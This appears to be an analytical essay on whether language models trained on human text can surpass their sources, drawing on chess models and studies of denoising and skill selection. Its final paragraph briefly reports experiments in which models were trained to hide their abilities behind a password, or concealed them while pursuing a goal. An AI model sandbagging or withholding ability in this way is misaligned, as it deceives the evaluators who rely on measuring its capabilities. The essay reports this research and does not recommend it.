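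An earlier version of the argument, quoted in notes by a forum user who signs as Eli, is that a Go program that imitates the Japanese master Shuusaku well enough to fool a scholar is harder to build than one that beats him. Chess fits this so far, since programs play better than any human, while even the best model of human moves often predicts the wrong one. But a model that imitates a master inexactly may be much less skilled than the master.

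Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky that such a model would become much smarter than humans in the limit. Before that point, he thinks it matters whether the model's useful reasoning is a means of predicting human text or is itself a prediction of how people reason. For example, one could ask a model to forecast the outcome of a news story directly, or to predict the words of a person reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second request gives better forecasts, the model is relying on the reasoning steps that people use.

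Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of the task is much evidence of a model's ability unless the model does the task well. For example, in a game of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the games takes no skill.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected that a model has limited resources and will not use them to predict random errors. The simplest way to predict a systematic error may be to run the process that produces it. Kulveit added that human brains also make predictions, of sensory input instead of text, and that this task has no ceiling either. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same comparison.

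In a later comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky narrowed its target to the belief that training on human text cannot produce abilities beyond those in the text. One reviewer still objected that the title is about what these models are, while the argument is only about their training task. The reviewer also thought the question had little practical importance by 2024, because developers now add many other kinds of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in effect disagrees in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), writing that the other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

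### An argument about a chess-playing GPT

In a dispute about chess in the replies to Yudkowsky, a commenter called titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained on all human chess games and no computer games. titotal argued that it would model how someone like Magnus Carlsen plays, and that Stockfish would crush it because Stockfish aims only at good chess. Later results mostly support this. Allie, trained on human games, needed search to reach a rating of about 2500, while DeepMind's network, trained on Stockfish's evaluations, reached 2895 without it. The comment's claim that GPT models had not learned to avoid illegal moves is out of date, since Karvonen's much smaller text model almost always makes legal ones.

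Tom Shlomi answered that the order of the text matters. If the training games name the winner before the moves, a user can ask for a game that White wins, and a good enough predictor would then play at a superhuman level. By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor would give each move m by White the probability

p(m | White wins) = p(m) · P(White wins | m) / P(White wins)

Suppose 55% of players fall into a trap and 45% avoid it, and White wins 10% of the games after the trap and 50% after the good move. Asking the model for a White win raises the good move's probability from 45% to about 80%. But if a subtle mistake lowers White's winning chances only from 50% to 45%, and both moves are equally popular, it raises the better move's probability only from 50% to about 53%.

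Asking the model for a win therefore helps it avoid errors that human opponents punish but does little to prevent others. A perfect predictor would respond with a typical human game that White won, which would not be superhuman play. Some of the wins it has learned to expect would also depend on mistakes that a strong opponent doesn't make.

### Four premises

To infer hidden ability in language models from this argument, one has to accept four claims: (1) predicting text well requires judging the author's skill, (2) a model trained on authors of many skill levels keeps the stronger authors' knowledge while imitating weaker ones, (3) developers can turn that knowledge into stronger behaviour, and (4) the resulting behaviour can surpass that of the best author in the training data.

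Chess gives good support to the claim that predicting what people do requires judging their skill. Karvonen's text models received no ratings, yet a probe could tell strong players from weak ones about 90% of the time, and changing the models' estimate of skill changed how well they played. But "requires" is a little strong, because the Maia network trained on 1900-rated players matched the moves of 1100-rated players only four or five percentage points less often than the network trained on 1100-rated players did.

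Existing chess models can predict strong players' moves without playing as well as those players. The Maia network for 1900-rated players predicts their moves better than the other Maia networks do, but plays hundreds of rating points below them in games with time to calculate. This bears on Yudkowsky's remark about text that took hours to write. Training rewards a network for reproducing the results of long thought, but the chess networks learned to do so only in part. Adding search made up much of the difference, and a larger network might close more of the gap.

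Maia-2 is the main evidence that a model keeps stronger knowledge while it imitates weak players. The knowledge is certainly in its weights, because it shows when the model is conditioned on a higher rating. There is moderate evidence that knowledge of simple facts, such as an attacked piece, is also active when the model is conditioned on a low rating, and weak evidence for anything that needs calculation. For example, a beginner may overlook an attack on a knight, while Maia-2 represents the attack and still predicts the blunder. This is closer to Yudkowsky's actress than to Kulveit's suggestion that the model runs the process that causes the error.

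A language model may be less stable than Maia-2. The part of Maia-2 that reads the board never receives the rating, which may be why simple facts survive at every rating. A language model receives cues about the author's level in the same text as everything else, so all its layers can respond to them. The direct evidence from text is mixed. *Playing Dumb* cites studies in which some language models simulated learners better than others, and in which the simulated novices sometimes kept expert reasoning.

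There is good evidence that developers can turn retained knowledge into stronger play, but each method needed outside information. Retraining Maia-2's last layer required the best moves as training targets, and Karvonen's steering required games labelled by rating. On an unsolved question, researchers have no correct answers to train a language model on, but they can still try to bring out its knowledge with a lower temperature or a prompt that implies an expert author.

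The claim that a model can exceed its best source has the least support. It rests on ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300, which passed the rating caps on their training games, while ChessFormer 1500 did not. Cunningham calls an AI superhuman in the "strong" sense if its average error is smaller than that of the best single person, and in the "super-strong" sense if it beats whoever answers best on each question.

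The two capped models met the strong standard, but a vote among players cannot meet the super-strong one, because the most popular move is one that somebody in the crowd would play. Cunningham argues that an imitator needs something besides voting to meet it, such as a way to combine what different people know, better assumptions about how the world is structured, or use of people's tacit knowledge. A model can learn tacit knowledge from judgements that people make but cannot explain. For example, people can often tell which of two summaries is better without being able to write the better one, so a model trained on their ratings can write better summaries than they do.

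### Three routes past the best source

Abreu and colleagues describe three ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. In *skill denoising*, the sources make different mistakes and the model averages them out. In *skill selection*, the model relies on whoever knows the subject. In *skill generalization*, it combines knowledge that no single source had in full.

In the denoising test, a model trained on 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts could still answer most questions correctly, because the experts' wrong answers were scattered. On a typical fact, 20 experts agree on the truth and 80 are wrong. The experiment created false beliefs by replacing the correct entity with a random one of the same kind, such as one country with another. With 50 countries to choose from, fewer than two experts on average would give each wrong answer.

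For selection, Abreu and colleagues' theorem requires the better expert on a question to supply more of the text about it, as when a lawyer writes more about law than a cryptographer does. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for the mixture to beat the better expert. Suppose one expert answers 90% of questions correctly in every subject and writes three quarters of the text, and the other answers 10% correctly and writes the rest. The condition holds, but the mixture is right only 70% of the time, compared with 90% for the better expert.

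The experiment on selection divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert different levels of knowledge in different clusters. An expert who knows a fraction s of a cluster writes down a fact from it with probability

αs + (1 − α)

where α sets how closely people keep to what they know. At α = 1, an expert never writes about a cluster that is wholly unknown to them. At α = 0.8, the expert writes one in five of its facts, all of them wrong. The average expert knew only 1% of the facts in one version and 10% in the other. With enough experts the model's accuracy came close to perfect in both, and it rose with α.

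Much of the reason for needing "enough" experts is coverage. If each of 100 experts knows a random 1% of the facts, about 37% of the facts are unknown to all of them. With 500 experts, that share falls below 1%. The experiment also seems easier than the situation that motivates it. Abreu and colleagues introduce selection as the remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but in the data they describe, each expert's errors are random, as in the denoising test. A vote could therefore have helped here too.

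Cunningham points out that selection can fail with real text. A model learns to answer questions about water like a hydrologist, and questions about astrology like an astrologer. When the people who write most about a subject know least about it, as with some conspiracy theories, learning to predict their text makes the model less accurate on that subject than the average person.

Generalization was the hardest route. Abreu and colleagues tested the model on questions that required combining two experts' facts, such as the birthplace of a person's employer. Accuracy rose steadily as they added up to 80,000 combined facts that a single expert did know, but the model still got most of the questions wrong. Letting it write down the intermediate fact helped much more. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knows each step. Their taxonomy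 does not cover discovering skills that no source had any part of.

The chess findings divide unevenly among the three routes.

| Route | Chess findings |
|---|---|
| Averaging out errors | ChessFormer 1000 and 1300 above their caps; maia1 above its training band; Allie's 124-point gain from greedy play against its strongest opponents |
| Relying on whoever knows | Stronger play at higher rating conditions; the gain from Karvonen's skill direction; the best moves recovered from Maia-2 at low conditions |
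| Combining knowledge no source had | No clear case; Allie's search is the nearest |

Only averaging has made a chess model stronger than its best source. The theorem about relying on whoever knows assumes that people select themselves by writing about what they know, whereas in the chess findings a user selects the stronger players through the rating condition, or a researcher selects them by steering the model. The strength of those players limits the gain.

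Allie's search combines two things the network learned separately, which moves people choose and how their games end, and finds better moves than the network does alone. Allie still did not surpass the players it learned from. The vote in the ChessFormers also depends on modest generalization, because most positions occur only once in the training games.

### Reading questions and the limits of removing errors

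Zhang and colleagues also tested low temperatures on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They ran several language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters and scored the answers by exact match, by F1 (here a measure of overlap with the correct answer) and by whether another language model judged them to mean the same as the correct answer. Lower temperatures gave better answers, which Zhang and colleagues regard as support for the chess result.

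The support is weak because nobody limited or measured the skill of the people whose text these models learned from, so the test can't show that a model surpasses its sources. It shows only that a model's most probable answer is right more often than a random draw from its answers, which is also true of a model far less skilled than its sources. The questions are also poorly suited to finding skill beyond that of the sources, since human readers decide which answers are correct. Cunningham notes that a computer can outscore people on such tasks by being more consistent, or because it is compared only with amateurs.

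Zhang and colleagues expected readers worried about superintelligent AI to cite their work, and they wrote that removing errors is not evidence of novel abstract reasoning. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* welcomes the study for a related reason. It interprets the result as a way of channelling collective intelligence that has little to do with a machine starting to think for itself.

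By removing the errors people make at individual steps, a model trained on human text could complete long tasks that the people it learned from almost never complete. Suppose a chess win requires ten accurate moves in a row, and 60% of players find each of them. If success on one move is independent of success on the others, a player finds all ten about 0.6% of the time, while a model that always plays the most popular move finds them every time. A long proof or computer program also fails if a single step is wrong, so the same reasoning could apply.

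This does not refute Zhang and colleagues. The vote still misses any necessary move that hardly anyone sees. Their denial also covers only the removal of errors. Abreu and colleagues measured a modest lead over simple guessing on joined questions, which is a small piece of evidence for a different mechanism.

### What chess has and text lacks

A chess game has a result, and Stockfish can score any move, so researchers can measure skill objectively. They can score some text almost as objectively, such as code that a computer can run or a calculation that it can check. Essays and advice have no comparable score, so a researcher who lowers a model's temperature cannot easily tell whether its answers became better or just more conventional.

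How well a model predicts human text or moves is a poor substitute for a direct measure of its skill. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that the average loss of language models can fall smoothly as they grow while performance on particular tasks improves, levels off or gets worse. Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale, since how often a model matches human moves is a poor guide to its playing strength.

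Yudkowsky's best examples are passages of text where nature or mathematics determines the next word. Chess records mostly lack such passages, because a person chose every move and only the result at the end resembles a fact about the world. The only chess finding that bears on this part of the argument is that Allie estimated the result about as accurately as Stockfish did.

Cunningham suggests that the wording of a prompt could matter for the same reason. A model asked where Venus will be in June should answer as a person would, but a model completing a record of where astronomers observed Venus might predict its true position, even if no person had worked out the pattern.

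Lichess gives every player a rating based on results. Writers have no such rating, and one person may be an expert on tax law and a beginner in chemistry. A language model has to infer a writer's level from style and subject, which are not always reliable signs of accuracy. To repeat the capped-rating experiment with text, a researcher would first have to decide whose writing falls below the cap.

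A typical chess position has only a few dozen legal moves, and everyone who finds the best one records it the same way. A correct answer in English can be worded in many ways, so its probability is split among them. Greedy decoding can then repeat a common misconception even though most people were right, just as it picks the trap in the chess position with four good moves. This is why Zhang and colleagues needed a second model to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. Grouping answers by meaning before counting them would make text more like chess in this respect.

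**Many people facing similar decisions.** Millions of chess players have had to decide what to do about an attacked queen, and many people have written about the capital of Switzerland. But only three people may have written about a question at the edge of a science, and two of them may have learned the answer from the third. In the denoising test by Abreu and colleagues, the simulated experts produced 100,000 paragraphs each and never read one another's work. Errors in real text spread by copying, so a false claim can appear more often than the true one. Chess players learn openings from the same books, but they make most of their blunders independently.

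### Judging ability from typical output

An answer sampled at temperature 1 reflects the model's prediction of what the kind of author suggested by the context would write. In chess, the same network has looked much stronger or weaker depending on how its moves were chosen. Against the strongest opponents, Allie performed 392 rating points higher when it searched than when it only sampled. An evaluator who wants to know what a language model can do should therefore vary the temperature, the skill level implied by the prompt and the room the model has to reason step by step. The size of the gains in chess does not indicate how large they would be in text.

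A model's earlier errors in the context can also hide its ability. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, presenting an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, described a chess analysis in which ChatGPT wrongly wrote that a queen had been captured. The mistake then becomes part of the text the model continues from, and the text drifts further from anything a chess book would contain. Another commenter proposed testing this by having the model play several games in a row and checking whether it plays worse in the later ones.

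Karvonen's models played badly after random opening moves partly because they predicted more bad play, and steering restored much of the lost strength. Similarly, a language model that looks incompetent late in a long, error-filled transcript may do much better in a new one.

Weak output does not always hide greater skill. Steering gained Karvonen's models little in games from the normal starting position, and no temperature lifted ChessFormer 1500 past its cap. But one failed attempt to draw out hidden skill does not show that there is none. On the same Maia-2 positions, amplifying features produced only about half as many best moves at the lowest skill conditions as retraining the last layer did. An evaluator who tried only the weaker method would have underestimated the model.

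The chess models play weakly because of their training data or their settings. *Playing Dumb* also cites experiments in which developers trained language models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and others in which models hid their abilities while pursuing a goal. Raising the temperature or asking for an expert's answer may not get one from a model trained to withhold it, and none of the chess models were trained that way.
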